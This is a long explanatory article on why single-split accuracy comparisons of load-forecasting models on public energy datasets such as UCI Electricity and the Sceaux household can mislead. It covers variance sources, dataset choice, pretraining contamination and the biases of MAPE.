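# Why single-split accuracy comparisons of forecasting models on public energy data can mislead, and what stronger protocols look like

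## What a single-split comparison measures

Electricity load forecasting means predicting how much power a house, a town or a whole grid will draw over the coming hours or days. Grid operators need these forecasts to schedule power stations, trade energy and plan repairs. Researchers who propose a new forecasting model usually test it and a few older models on a public record of past consumption, then report the errors in a table. Many of these tables come from a single-split comparison, in which the researchers divide one dataset once, into an earlier part for training and a later part for testing, and rank the models by their error on the later part.

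A single-split comparison measures the gap between two models' errors. Some of that gap may reflect a lasting difference between the models. The rest comes from the choice of house or grid, the months in the test set, chance in training, and the effort spent tuning each model.

### One house, one day ahead

In Sceaux, near Paris, a meter recorded one household's power use minute by minute from December 2006 to November 2010. The UCI repository, a public archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, distributes the record, known as IHEPC for short. Suppose it is midnight at the end of a Tuesday and the task is to predict the house's average load in each of the next 24 hours. A point forecast gives a single number for each hour, for instance 1.8 kilowatts between seven and eight on Wednesday evening, with no range around it. Midnight is the forecast origin, the last moment whose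 data the model may use. The horizon is the distance from the origin to the predicted hour, here anything from 1 to 24 hours. The lookback window is the stretch of past load that the model receives as input, perhaps the last day or the last week. Write $y_t$ for the load in hour $t$, $L$ for the length of the lookback window and $\theta$ for the numbers that training adjusts. The forecast is then

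$$\hat y_{t+h} = f_\theta(y_{t-L+1},\dots,y_t), \qquad h = 1,\dots,24.$$

The author fits $\theta$ on the training data. Other choices, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the length $L$, stay fixed during training. The author tries several values for these and keeps those with the lowest error on separate validation data. The test data are used only at the end. For example, *A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2026) uses the last year of each load series for testing, the year before it for validation, and up to four earlier years for training. If an author instead picks settings by their test error, information from the future enters the model, a form of leakage, and the reported error tends to be too low.

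The result of a comparison also depends on chance. Training a neural network starts from random weights and uses the training examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. A training run is one complete fit from one seed. Two runs of the same network on the same data with different seeds generally produce different weights and errors.

A baseline is a model included for comparison. The simplest for the Sceaux house is a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the load from the same hour of the last known day or week. ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, used both versions on this house and seven other series, and found that the choice of baseline can greatly change how much better a model appears. For one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, a pretrained network's error was 41.0% lower than that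 of the weekly repeat, but only 10.5% lower than that of a simple rule ChandraMohan had selected on validation data.

Three measures of error recur throughout the literature, each an average over all $n$ forecast hours in the test:

- Mean absolute error, $\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |y - \hat y|$, is the average size of the miss, in kilowatts for the house.
- Mean squared error, $\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (y - \hat y)^2$, gives large misses much more weight.
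- Root mean squared error, $\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$, brings the squared measure back to kilowatts.

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one model misses by 0.5 kW in every hour of a day, while another is exact for 23 hours and misses by 6 kW in the hour when the oven and water heater run together. The second model has the lower MAE (0.25 against 0.5 kW) but the higher RMSE (1.22 against 0.5 kW). Load papers often add MAPE, the average of the absolute error divided by the actual value, which is easy to read but can become very large when the load is close to zero.

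### The usual comparison, step by step

In the usual procedure, applied here to the Sceaux house, the author fills the gaps in the record, averages the minute readings into hourly ones and rescales the values. The first 80% of the record, which ends in February 2010, becomes the training data. The author trains each model once, uses it to forecast the remaining months, and averages its errors into a single figure. The model with the lowest figure wins. The test period includes a spring, a summer and an autumn, but no December or January.

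*From ARIMA to Attention* (Veluru, Marella and Erukude, 2026) is a recent single-split comparison of four models on hourly load from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, D.C. ARIMA is a classical statistical model that predicts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. The LSTM is a neural network that processes the input hour by hour, keeping information from earlier hours, and the BiLSTM does the same in both directions. The Transformer relates all the input hours to one another at once, through a mechanism called attention.

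Veluru and colleagues filled missing hours by linear interpolation, scaled the series to lie between 0 and 1, and cut it into pairs of 24 input hours and 24 target hours. The earlier 80% of the pairs went into training and the later 20% into the test. All three networks had the same learning rate (the step size of training), the same batch size and 50 passes through the training data. The results were these:

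| Model | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 230 | 300 | 8.2% |
| LSTM | 145 | 210 | 4.5% |
| BiLSTM | 132 | 195 | 4.2% |
| Transformer | 120 | 180 | 3.8% |

Veluru and colleagues derive a relative improvement of about 9.5% from the last two rows and call it strong evidence for Transformers in load forecasting. Several parts of the design are sound. The split respects time order, the networks share their data and training schedule, and the code is public. But the paper mentions no validation data, seeds, repeated runs or seasonal naive forecast. The authors also credit the Transformer's lead to its ability to capture long-range dependencies and daily and weekly patterns, although a 24-hour lookback window is too short to contain a weekly pattern.

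It is also unclear which load was forecast. The paper gives no years and describes the series as PJM's total system load. The public files, as listed on Baselight's *Hourly Energy Consumption* page, contain eleven regional series besides one for PJM's own load, with lengths from about 33,000 to 145,000 hours. Dividing MAE by MAPE always gives a weighted average of the load. For the Transformer that is 120 / 0.038, or about 3,160, and the other rows give between 2,800 and 3,220. *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024) gives PJM's peak load as 165,563 megawatts. If the MAE is in megawatts, the series is probably from one of the smaller regions, but anyone repeating the comparison would have to guess which one.

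### Why fixed splits became common

Researchers have good reasons to use a single split. It requires only one training run per model, and each additional split or seed requires more. The tutorial *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) acknowledges that a single fixed origin is faster and easier to implement than the alternatives. Another argument is that fairness requires comparing models on the same examples, which *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) accepts as valid up to a point.

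A fixed split also lets authors reuse published results. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) describes how the evaluation used for Informer, a Transformer variant, became the standard in long-term forecasting, which often means forecasting several days or weeks ahead. That evaluation uses fixed datasets, horizons such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and tables of MSE and MAE. A later author can train only the new model and copy the rest of the table. *AverageTime* (2024), a typical case, takes its rivals' results from two earlier papers. This helps small groups without much computing power, and it avoids the suspicion that the author ran a rival's code badly.

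Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto agree that standardisation made results easier to compare, but argue that it also narrowed what counts as progress to small reductions in two averages. Copying tables from earlier papers also passes on any fault in the original set-up. Hewamalage and colleagues found an example in a widely used exchange-rate dataset. Repeating the last known rate beat Autoformer, a well-known Transformer variant, at every horizon they tried (an MSE of 0.078 against 0.149 at 96 days), and they list eight later papers that used the same data without checking against this baseline.

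### From one draw to an expected gap

What a reader wants from such a table is the error to expect from each model on future data, when someone has tuned all the models with equal care. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, write this quantity down for machine learning in general. For a learning algorithm $F$, which turns training data and a random seed $\xi$ into a finished model, it is

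$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big[\text{error of } F(\text{train},\xi) \text{ on test}\big],$$

an average over test data, training data and seeds. Tuning counts as part of $F$, as long as it draws only on the training data. A single split puts one test set, one training set and one seed in place of the three averages, so the figure in the table is one draw from a distribution whose width the table does not give.

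A utility choosing between two trained models for its own district needs to know only how those two will perform on future load, so it doesn't need the full average. But the claim that Transformers forecast load better than LSTMs is about learning algorithms, so the seed and the training data matter too.

The formula of Eve and colleagues assumes independent examples, which one can shuffle and split again. Hourly load data don't meet this assumption. Forecasts for the Sceaux house from midnight and from one in the morning share 23 of their 24 target hours, so a test with thousands of forecasts provides far less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. ChandraMohan had 840 forecast origins in each complete 42-day test period but estimated the number of independent week-sized blocks at about five. For load data, the counterpart of reshuffling is rolling-origin evaluation,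 which moves the origin forward through the record and can retrain the model along the way.

With this in hand one can take a measured gap apart. Let $\hat g$ be the BiLSTM's measured error minus the Transformer's, so that a positive value favours the Transformer. Then

$$\hat g = g + e_{\text{data}} + e_{\text{period}} + e_{\text{tuning}} + e_{\text{run}}.$$

The expected gap $g$ is the average over all the houses or grids that the claim covers, over future periods and over training runs, with an equal tuning budget for both models. The other terms appear as one fixes these things in turn:

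- **Dataset:** $e_{\text{data}}$ is the change in the average gap on moving from all those houses or grids to the one in the dataset, whose habits may suit one model better.
- **Test period:** $e_{\text{period}}$ is the further change on moving to the months in the test, with their own weather and holidays.
- **Tuning:** $e_{\text{tuning}}$ is the change on replacing equally tuned settings with the ones the author actually used.
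- **Training run:** $e_{\text{run}}$ is what remains, the luck of the particular seeds.

With these definitions the terms add up exactly, though their sizes depend on the order in which we fix the factors. More seeds shrink only $e_{\text{run}}$, a longer or repeated test shrinks $e_{\text{period}}$, and only more datasets can shrink $e_{\text{data}}$. The tuning term may not average out, because an author who tunes the new model more carefully than the other models biases the gap in the same direction every time. Using the same settings for every model does not remove the tuning term either, because a learning rate that suits a Transformer may work poorly for an LSTM.

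Bouthillier and colleagues measured these effects by varying one source of chance at a time, with 200 seeds for each source within training, on five tasks in image recognition, language and molecular biology. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and the hyperparameter search added about as much as the starting weights. Together the effects were of the same order as the improvements reported in papers in those fields. None of the five tasks was forecasting, so the proportions may not carry over. For long-term forecasting, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tested eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks in the hyperparameter search, and report that slight changes to the set-up drastically alter which models lead.

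The PJM table shows a gap of 0.4 percentage points of MAPE between BiLSTM and Transformer, but provides nothing from which to estimate any of the four effects. *Hopformer* (2026) reports the spread across forecast origins separately from the spread across seeds, and notes that after a single run the spread across seeds is undefined, not zero. Suppose, for illustration, that dataset, test period and training run each shift the gap by a typical 0.2 points, independently of one another. Their joint effect is then typically $\sqrt{3 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.35$ points, and if it follows a bell curve, two equally good models would show a gap of at least 0.4 points in either direction about one time in four. Chance variation of that size is far too small to explain ARIMA's deficit of 4.4 points, but the baseline itself is in doubt because the PJM paper mentions no seasonal terms, and Hewamalage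 and colleagues regard an ARIMA model without them as plainly the wrong tool for hourly load.

Even if we knew $g$ exactly, we would not know what caused it. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) compares several networks trained on the hourly loads of 321 customers from the UCI Electricity data, with and without a small set of parameters specific to each customer. The Transformer variant iTransformer narrowly beat another variant, Crossformer, with those parameters (an MSE of 0.139 against 0.141) but lost to it without them (0.154 against 0.146). Papers often don't report whether a model has such parameters, and Moretti and colleagues had to check the code. The PJM comparison has a similar ambiguity. By the dimensions given in the paper, the Transformer has about 12.6 million weights and the LSTM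 about 0.2 million, so even a lead that held up in every repetition could be due to size rather than attention.

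## The public energy datasets and how their choice decides the winner

When models are compared on one dataset, part of the accuracy gap between them is specific to that house or grid. Load-forecasting papers often rely on two datasets from the UCI repository, one covering 370 clients in Portugal and the other a house in Sceaux. The two pose very different problems, and researchers often use copies that differ from the originals.

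### UCI Electricity and its versions

*ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* (Trindade, 2015) contains the loads of 370 Portuguese clients from the start of 2011 to the end of 2014. The file has one column per client and 140,256 rows, one per quarter-hour. The values are in kilowatts, and dividing a value by four gives the kilowatt-hours used in that quarter-hour. Trindade does not describe the clients, but Hugging Face, which redistributes the data, calls them substations on its *Electricity Load Diagrams* page.

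Officially the dataset has no missing values, but some of its zeros do not mean that a client used no power. Clients who joined after the start of 2011 have zeros for the period before they joined. Every day in the file has 96 rows, even when the clocks change. On the 23-hour day in March, all clients therefore have zeros between 1 and 2 a.m., and on the 25-hour day in October, the rows for that hour hold two hours of consumption. An accurate forecast of the true load will have large errors in both hours, and percentage error is undefined wherever the recorded load is zero.

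Most neural-network papers use a smaller hourly version from Lai, Chang and colleagues (2017), who introduced the LSTNet network in *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*. They converted the data to hourly values and kept 321 clients from 2012 to 2014, or 26,304 hours. They dropped 2011 because some columns were zero, according to the documentation of torch_timeseries, a Python library. Hyndman, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Electricity Hourly Dataset*, distribute the 321 series through the Monash archive, another common source of test data. The selection favours long-standing clients, so researchers cannot use the hourly version to test how well a model handles a new customer with a short history.

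Copies of the hourly version differ in several ways:

- **Number of clients:** Hugging Face offers one version with all 370 clients and another with those active from 2012 to 2014. By its count there are 320 of these, not 321.
- **Test period:** Lai and colleagues tested on the last 20% of the record, about seven months from late May 2014. With the default settings, Hugging Face's 370-client version uses only the last seven days of 2014, between Christmas and New Year.
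- **Units:** An hourly value can be the average of four quarter-hour readings or their sum, which is four times as large. Percentage errors stay the same, but an MAE from one copy is not comparable with an MAE from the other.
- **Time labels:** The first label in the raw file is 00:15 on 1 January 2011 and the last is midnight at the end of 2014, according to *Time Series Dataset*, so each label seems to mark the end of its quarter-hour. Anyone who groups rows by the hour in the label shifts every hourly value by 15 minutes.

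### The Sceaux household

The page for the second dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Individual Household Electric Power Consumption* (2012), lists 2,075,259 one-minute readings from the house. Forecasters usually predict the total active power, in kilowatts. The file also records reactive power, voltage, current, and watt-hours from three sub-meters, which cover the kitchen, the laundry room, and the water heater and air conditioner together. The hot plates run on gas, so part of the cooking does not appear in the electrical load.

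About 1.25% of the rows have no measurements, or some 26,000 minutes (18 days). Ozcan, Catal and Kasif (2021), in *Energy Load Forecasting Using a Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network*, put the share below 0.0001%, or about two minutes in four years. They filled the gaps with the previous day's readings. Any filled hours left in the test period favour a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the previous day, because its error on those hours is always zero.

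The name "UCI" is used for more than one dataset. The files that Xiong (2024) shares under the title *UCI dataset* contain 320 of the Portuguese clients, while Ozcan and colleagues use "UCI" for the French household. A reader can usually tell the datasets apart by the number of series, or by the average load, which is 1.09 kW for the French household.

Papers often group both datasets with the ETT (electricity transformer temperature) sets. Each ETT set has seven columns, and the usual target column, OT, is the temperature of the transformer's oil. Oil temperature depends on load, the weather and the transformer itself. Many results tables average the error over all seven columns, which mixes the temperature with six measurements of load. A low error on ETT is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast how much electricity a town or household will use.

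### Why one house is harder to predict than many

Suppose that $N$ houses each use $w$ kilowatts on average, and that each house's load also has an unpredictable part with standard deviation $\sigma$. If these parts are independent, their sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, while the total load is $Nw$. The relative error is then

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt N}{Nw} = \frac{\sigma}{w\sqrt N},$$

so a hundred houses together have a tenth of the relative error of one. One family's late dinner cancels out against another's early one. A cold evening does not cancel out, because it raises the load in all the houses at once.

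Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, measured both effects with a year of hourly data from over 180,000 customers of the Californian utility PG&E. They drew random groups of between one and more than 100,000 homes, forecast each group's total load, and divided the RMSE by the mean load. This ratio is the coefficient of variation, or CV. For forecasts of the whole next day they obtained

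$$\text{CV}(W) = \sqrt{\frac{3562}{W} + 41.9}\ \%,$$

where $W$ is the group's mean load in kilowatts. The first term shrinks as the group grows. The second is the shared part, and it keeps the error above about 6.5% however many homes the group contains. An average home in the data used 1.05 kW, so the formula gives roughly these errors:

| Mean load | Number of homes | Day-ahead CV |
|---|---|---|
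| 1 kW | 1 | 60% |
| 10 kW | 10 | 20% |
| 100 kW | 100 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 kW | 1,000 | 6.7% |

These figures come from one fairly simple model, and Sevlian and Rajagopal point out that methods tuned to a particular dataset often achieve errors below 6.5%. The Sceaux house may not follow the Californian curve, because its occupants have their own habits and the climate is different. But a difference this large means that a relative error from one house cannot be compared directly with one from a grid, since 30% may be good for the house and 3% may be poor for a whole country.

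Aggregation also affects how well a test can distinguish between models. Sevlian and Rajagopal fitted the same kind of curve to five hour-ahead models: three linear ones, a support vector regression (a method that ignores errors below a set size) and a small neural network. The part of the error that dominates for a single home was almost the same for all five, with fitted values from 52.9% to 55.8% at 1 kW and overlapping confidence intervals. The error floor for very large groups ranged from 1.19% to 2.13%. They concluded that most methods applied to small loads overfit random noise, and called this conclusion somewhat controversial. The data do not fully support it, since models with overlapping intervals can still differ, and a newer network might find structure that these five missed. The fits suggest that a household test needs far more data than a grid test to detect a given relative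 difference between models.

The best model can also change with the size of the load. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes a study by Humeau and colleagues in which linear regression was best for single households and support vector regression was best for groups of more than 32. In a study of 3,639 Irish smart meters, a flexible model of the whole error distribution was best for individual homes, and a model with normally distributed errors was best for their combined load. But in a study of 32,000 customers, Mirowski and colleagues found that the same two methods did best for customers, feeders and the whole system.

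Data from one house is a reasonable test for a device that will serve one house, such as a home battery controller. It can also show how well a model handles sharp peaks and irregular habits. *Hourly Short Term Load Forecasting for Residential Buildings and Energy Communities* (2025) reports that weekly patterns in homes stay within narrow limits, while the load within single hours varies hugely with what people do. But the four years of minute readings from Sceaux cover only one household, so they cannot show how often a model would win in other houses, and they are even less informative about substations or grids.

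UCI Electricity has many more series, but they all come from one country and the same few years, so they share largely the same holidays and weather. Papers that use it usually report the average error across clients. That average does not measure how well a model would forecast the clients' total demand, which is closer to what a grid operator needs.

### How much the choice of datasets can change the ranking

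The paper behind the 321-client version already contains a reversal. Lai and colleagues compared an autoregressive model (AR), which predicts a weighted sum of past values, with a GRU, a neural network similar to the LSTM. They tuned both on validation data. The table gives the RMSE relative to that of always predicting the overall mean, 24 steps ahead:

| Dataset | AR | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Electricity | 0.105 | 0.130 |
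| Exchange rates | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| Road traffic | 0.629 | 0.563 |
| Solar power | 0.870 | 0.485 |

The linear model beats the network by 19% on UCI Electricity, but the network beats the linear model by 44% on the solar data. Both are energy datasets, so an author who tested on only one would report a different winner depending on which they chose.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested how much the choice of datasets can change a method's ranking. They ran thirteen forecasting methods, seven classical and six neural, on a pool of well-known datasets, then looked for small subsets that favoured each method. They ranked the methods by symmetric MAPE, a variant of the percentage error. If the pool has thirteen datasets, as their text states, there are 715 possible subsets of four. With four datasets chosen in a method's favour, 46% of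 the methods (six of the thirteen) could appear best and 77% could appear in the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but even with six, 77% of the methods could reach the top three.

These shares describe what an author could achieve by choosing datasets after seeing the results. Roque and colleagues include accidental selection in their definition of cherry-picking, but an author who fixes the datasets in advance would produce a false winner less often than the shares suggest. Their pool also contains no consumption data. It is mostly monthly, quarterly and yearly series from business and economics, and only the two hourly ETT sets relate to electricity. Load datasets resemble one another more than the datasets in this pool do, so the effect among them may be smaller. The risk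 is still greatest for a paper that uses a single dataset, because its results cannot show whether that dataset is unrepresentative.

Adding datasets helps less if one of them dominates the average. In the 2025 version of their study, Brigato and colleagues averaged the MSE of several models over 14 datasets, then again without MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which all the models had unusually large errors. In the table, DLinear is a simple linear model, while PatchTST, TimeXer and iTransformer are Transformer variants. The last column gives each model's results on UCI Electricity alone.

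| Model | All 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery | UCI Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.162 |
| PatchTST | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.164 |
| TimeXer | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.170 |
| iTransformer | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.166 |

Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer's MSE is about 0.14 lower than TimeXer's. Nearly all of that lead comes from MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings, where iTransformer's MSE was 1.69 and TimeXer's was 3.65. Without MotorImagery, iTransformer is still first, but by a margin too small to matter.

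The order on UCI Electricity is almost the reverse of the overall order. DLinear, last in both averages, has the lowest error there, although the best and worst models' errors differ by only about 5%. A utility that picked its model by the 14-dataset average would be relying mainly on how well the models predict brain signals. It would do better to look at results for loads like its own, and at each dataset's results separately.

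### Periodic data and simple models

Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, object to the standard datasets for another reason. Series such as electricity use, traffic and temperature repeat strongly from day to day and week to week. One can write such a series as

$$X(t) = P(t) + T(t),$$

where $P$ repeats exactly after a fixed period and $T$ is a slowly changing trend. Once a model accounts for $P$, little remains to learn, and a small linear model can learn most of it. A large network then scores well mainly by reproducing the repetition. If its authors compare it only with other large networks, nobody sees that a simple model would have done about as well. Saqur and colleagues want researchers to retire these datasets or add less regular ones, and to include classical baselines in every comparison.

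Saqur and colleagues' own results come only from the ETT sets. On ETTh1, 96 hours ahead, an autoregressive model had an MSE of 0.358, compared with 0.386 for iTransformer and 0.460 for PatchTST. The best pretrained models were about level with the autoregressive one. But Saqur and colleagues ran the autoregressive model themselves and copied most of the network results from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. DLinear appears three times in their table because its results come from three sources, which give its MSE on ETTh2 at 720 hours as 0.605, 0.743 and 0.839.

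The first part of the argument holds for UCI Electricity, which records actual load. Lai and colleagues plotted the autocorrelation of randomly chosen clients' load and found clear daily and weekly repetition. Simple models also do well on these data. DLinear leads in the table above, and the autoregressive model beats the GRU.

The claim that complexity adds nothing has weaker support. LSTNet, the best model in this case, had an error 13% lower than the autoregressive model's at 3 hours ahead and 4% lower at 24 hours. It adds a neural network to an autoregressive model instead of replacing it. On most of the datasets Lai and colleagues used to test LSTNet's parts, removing the autoregressive part hurt performance more than removing any other.

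Periodic datasets are useful for testing load forecasts, despite the proposal to retire them, because electricity load is itself periodic. People sleep at night and offices close at weekends, and a grid operator would learn little from a test without these patterns. The standard datasets are too similar to one another to support claims about forecasting in general, but they are suitable for claims about load if the comparison includes a seasonal naive forecast and a well-fitted linear model to show how much of the accuracy comes from repetition alone.

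The reply answers only part of the objection. An average over all hours gives little weight to times when the pattern breaks, such as public holidays, heat waves or the first weeks after a factory closes. Bad forecasts are often most expensive at these times. Authors can report the error for these hours separately without changing datasets. The problem is smaller for the Sceaux house, since small loads are generally less seasonal than large ones, but its data is much noisier.

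### When a pretrained model has already seen the data

Pretrained forecasting models, a newer type also called time series foundation models, may be tested on data they trained on even when the test dataset is correctly split by date. These models train once on a huge collection of series from many fields, and can then forecast a new series from its recent values without further training. Their developers assemble the training collection largely from public archives, which also supply test data for other studies. If the collection includes all of UCI Electricity, the model has already trained on the test period of any later study that uses that dataset.

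Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) think training collections probably already include parts of the older public datasets, so they built a new benchmark, TIME, from 50 fresh datasets. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced which data 22 published models had used. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. One Australian electricity demand dataset was training data for two models and supposedly unseen test data for two others.

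Different names make overlaps hard to spot. Trindade's file is called "Electricity" in some collections and "ECL" in others. Meyer and colleagues also noticed that the training data for TimesFM, a pretrained model, appear to include an hourly traffic dataset from the benchmark on which its developers reported results.

They also describe an indirect form of leakage. A model that was not trained on the Portuguese clients may still have been trained on other series from the same months, such as Iberian weather or the Spanish grid's load. If a heat wave affected both, the training data contain information about the test period. Because a split by series does not prevent this, the test period has to be later than all the training data.

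How much this inflates scores is still uncertain. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%. In their own experiment with a small Transformer, adding correlated series from the test period changed the error by about 12% on average.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect in a model that people use in practice. They tested Chronos, a family of pretrained models, on daily rainfall from American gauges. They compared gauges that were in Chronos's training files, which they confirmed value by value, with gauges from the same network and years that were not. Chronos did no better on the gauges it had trained on. After adjusting for differences in difficulty, they estimated that any advantage was below 5.2% of the model's training loss, or below 5.7%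 if nearby gauges count as related.

This result may not carry over to load, because rainfall is a favourable case for it. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of these records only about once. When they planted exact copies of series in the training data of several models, most of the models began to show an advantage after 8 to 80 exposures. UCI Electricity exists in many copies, so a carelessly assembled collection could include it several times. In Brigato and colleagues' results, only about 5% separated the four models on UCI Electricity, so even a modest advantage for one pretrained competitor could decide the order.

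One remedy is to add data recorded after the models' training data end. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses a price dataset from a 2014 competition and a new one from 2025, which is later than the disclosed real-world training data of the models it tests. All the models are tested on the same new data, so their ranking on it is fair in this respect. But if a pretrained model does worse on the new data than on the old, leakage is only one possible reason. In the rainfall study, recent data were easier to forecast than older data for reasons unrelated to training, and that difference was about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges.

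A pretrained model may have seen the test data during training, a problem that models trained from scratch on the earlier part of a file do not have. Anyone who includes a pretrained model in a comparison on UCI Electricity or the Sceaux house should first search the model's published list of training data for every name the dataset goes by. If the list is incomplete, the model's score on that dataset cannot be treated as accuracy on unseen data.

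## MAPE and the scale on which errors are reported

With the dataset fixed, the measured gap between two models still depends on how the author turns thousands of hourly errors into one figure. The most common choice for load forecasts, according to *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018), is the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{y_i}.$$

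MAPE divides each error by the load in the same hour, so the same error counts for more when the load is small. Suppose a model forecasts 0.5 kW for an hour in which a house uses 0.2 kW, and 2.5 kW for an hour in which it uses 3.0 kW. The errors are 0.3 and 0.5 kW, or 150% and 17% of the load, and their average gives a MAPE of 83%. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which divides the total absolute error by the total load, is 0.8 / 3.2, or 25%. The first hour contributes 90% of the MAPE, although it has the smaller error and only 6% of the energy use.

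### Loads at or near zero

MAPE is undefined if the load in any test hour is zero. Some authors leave those hours out, as *NSW-EPNews* (2025) does with zero electricity prices. The online textbook chapter *Error measures* objects that this treats the forecasts for those times as unimportant. Replacing the zero with a small constant is no better. With a constant of 0.001 kW, an error of 0.5 kW becomes 50,000%, and one such hour among a thousand adds 50 percentage points to the MAPE. Symmetric MAPE, which divides by the average of the forecast and actual values, gives an error of 200% for a zero load whatever the (non-zero) forecast was. In UCI Electricity, these choices affect even clients whose load never falls to zero, because the raw file has a false zero hour every March.

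Small loads cause similar trouble. In *Household Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Veit, Goebel and colleagues (2014) tested several methods on appliance data from a house in Bavaria and one in the United States. The average MAPE was about 30% for the first and 85% for the second, and single results ranged from 5% to over 100%. In the Bavarian house, 70% of the power readings lay between 25 and 30 watts. A constant forecast of 27 watts would miss each of those by at most 10%. If all the other readings were higher, it would miss them by less than 100%, so its MAPE over all readings would be below 37%. The comparison with the 30% average is rough because Veit and colleagues averaged the readings over 15 to 60 minutes, but a forecast that never predicts a change in demand would still have a respectable MAPE.

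Household peaks also vary in timing, which is one reason *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) considers MAPE unsuitable for individual homes. Take a house that draws 0.3 kW except for one hour at 3.0 kW. A forecast that predicts the right peak one hour late is wrong by 90% in the peak hour and by 900% in the next. A flat forecast of 0.3 kW is also wrong by 90% in the peak hour but exact in the next. The late forecast has twice the MAE of the flat one, but eleven times the MAPE. One proposed variant takes the arctangent of each percentage error, which caps the contribution of any single hour, but the result can no longer be read as a percentage.

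### Why low forecasts do well

A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of the load, as long as it is not negative. A forecast that is too high has no such limit. Suppose a house will use 0.5 kW with probability 0.4, or 2.0 kW with probability 0.6 if the water heater comes on. A model that knows these probabilities, but not which case will occur, must choose one number:

| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected MAE | Expected RMSE |
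|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 100% | 1.40 kW | 1.58 kW |
| 0.5 kW | 45% | 0.90 kW | 1.16 kW |
| 1.4 kW (the mean) | 90% | 0.72 kW | 0.73 kW |
| 2.0 kW (the median) | 120% | 0.60 kW | 0.95 kW |

A different forecast scores best on each measure. The forecast of 2.0 kW has the lowest MAE because it is exactly right more than half the time, but its MAPE is higher than that of a forecast of zero.

The general rule follows from one derivative. If the load has probability density $f(y)$, a forecast of $x$ has the expected percentage error

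$$J(x)=\int_0^\infty \frac{|x-y|}{y}\,f(y)\,dy .$$

Raising $x$ slightly increases the error for every load below $x$ and reduces it for every load above, in both cases at a rate of $1/y$. Therefore

$$J'(x)=\int_0^x \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy-\int_x^\infty \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy,$$

and the best forecast is the value at which the two integrals are equal. That value is the median of a distribution with density proportional to $f(y)/y$, in other words a median in which each possible load has a weight of $1/y$. For the house with the water heater, the weights are 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the low load and 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.3 for the high one. The low load has 73% of the total weight, so it is the weighted median.

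Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, presents this rule alongside the better-known rules that the best forecast is the mean under squared error and the ordinary median under absolute error. He also simulated three forecasters predicting a volatile asset price. One knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean, one always predicted 5, and one always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant 0.05 had the lowest average percentage error, about one eighteenth that of the forecaster who knew the process.

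That simulation is an extreme case because its price is often very close to zero. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) shows when the expected MAPE is infinite. It is infinite for every forecast except zero if the probability of a load below $\varepsilon$ shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but finite if that probability shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The MAPE measured in a real test is finite as long as no load is zero, but when the expected MAPE is infinite, a few of the smallest loads largely determine the measured value.

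When a forecast is too low, grid operators may schedule too little generation. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) warns that a model could achieve a low MAPE by constantly underpredicting and proposes that authors also report how often the forecast was too low.

### Models trained on different errors

Training also uses an error measure, called the loss, which the model learns to minimise. A network trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean, and one trained on absolute error learns to forecast the median. If both had learned the exact distribution of the load of the house above, the first would forecast 1.4 kW and the second 2.0 kW. Their MAPEs would be 90% and 120%, a difference due entirely to the choice of loss.

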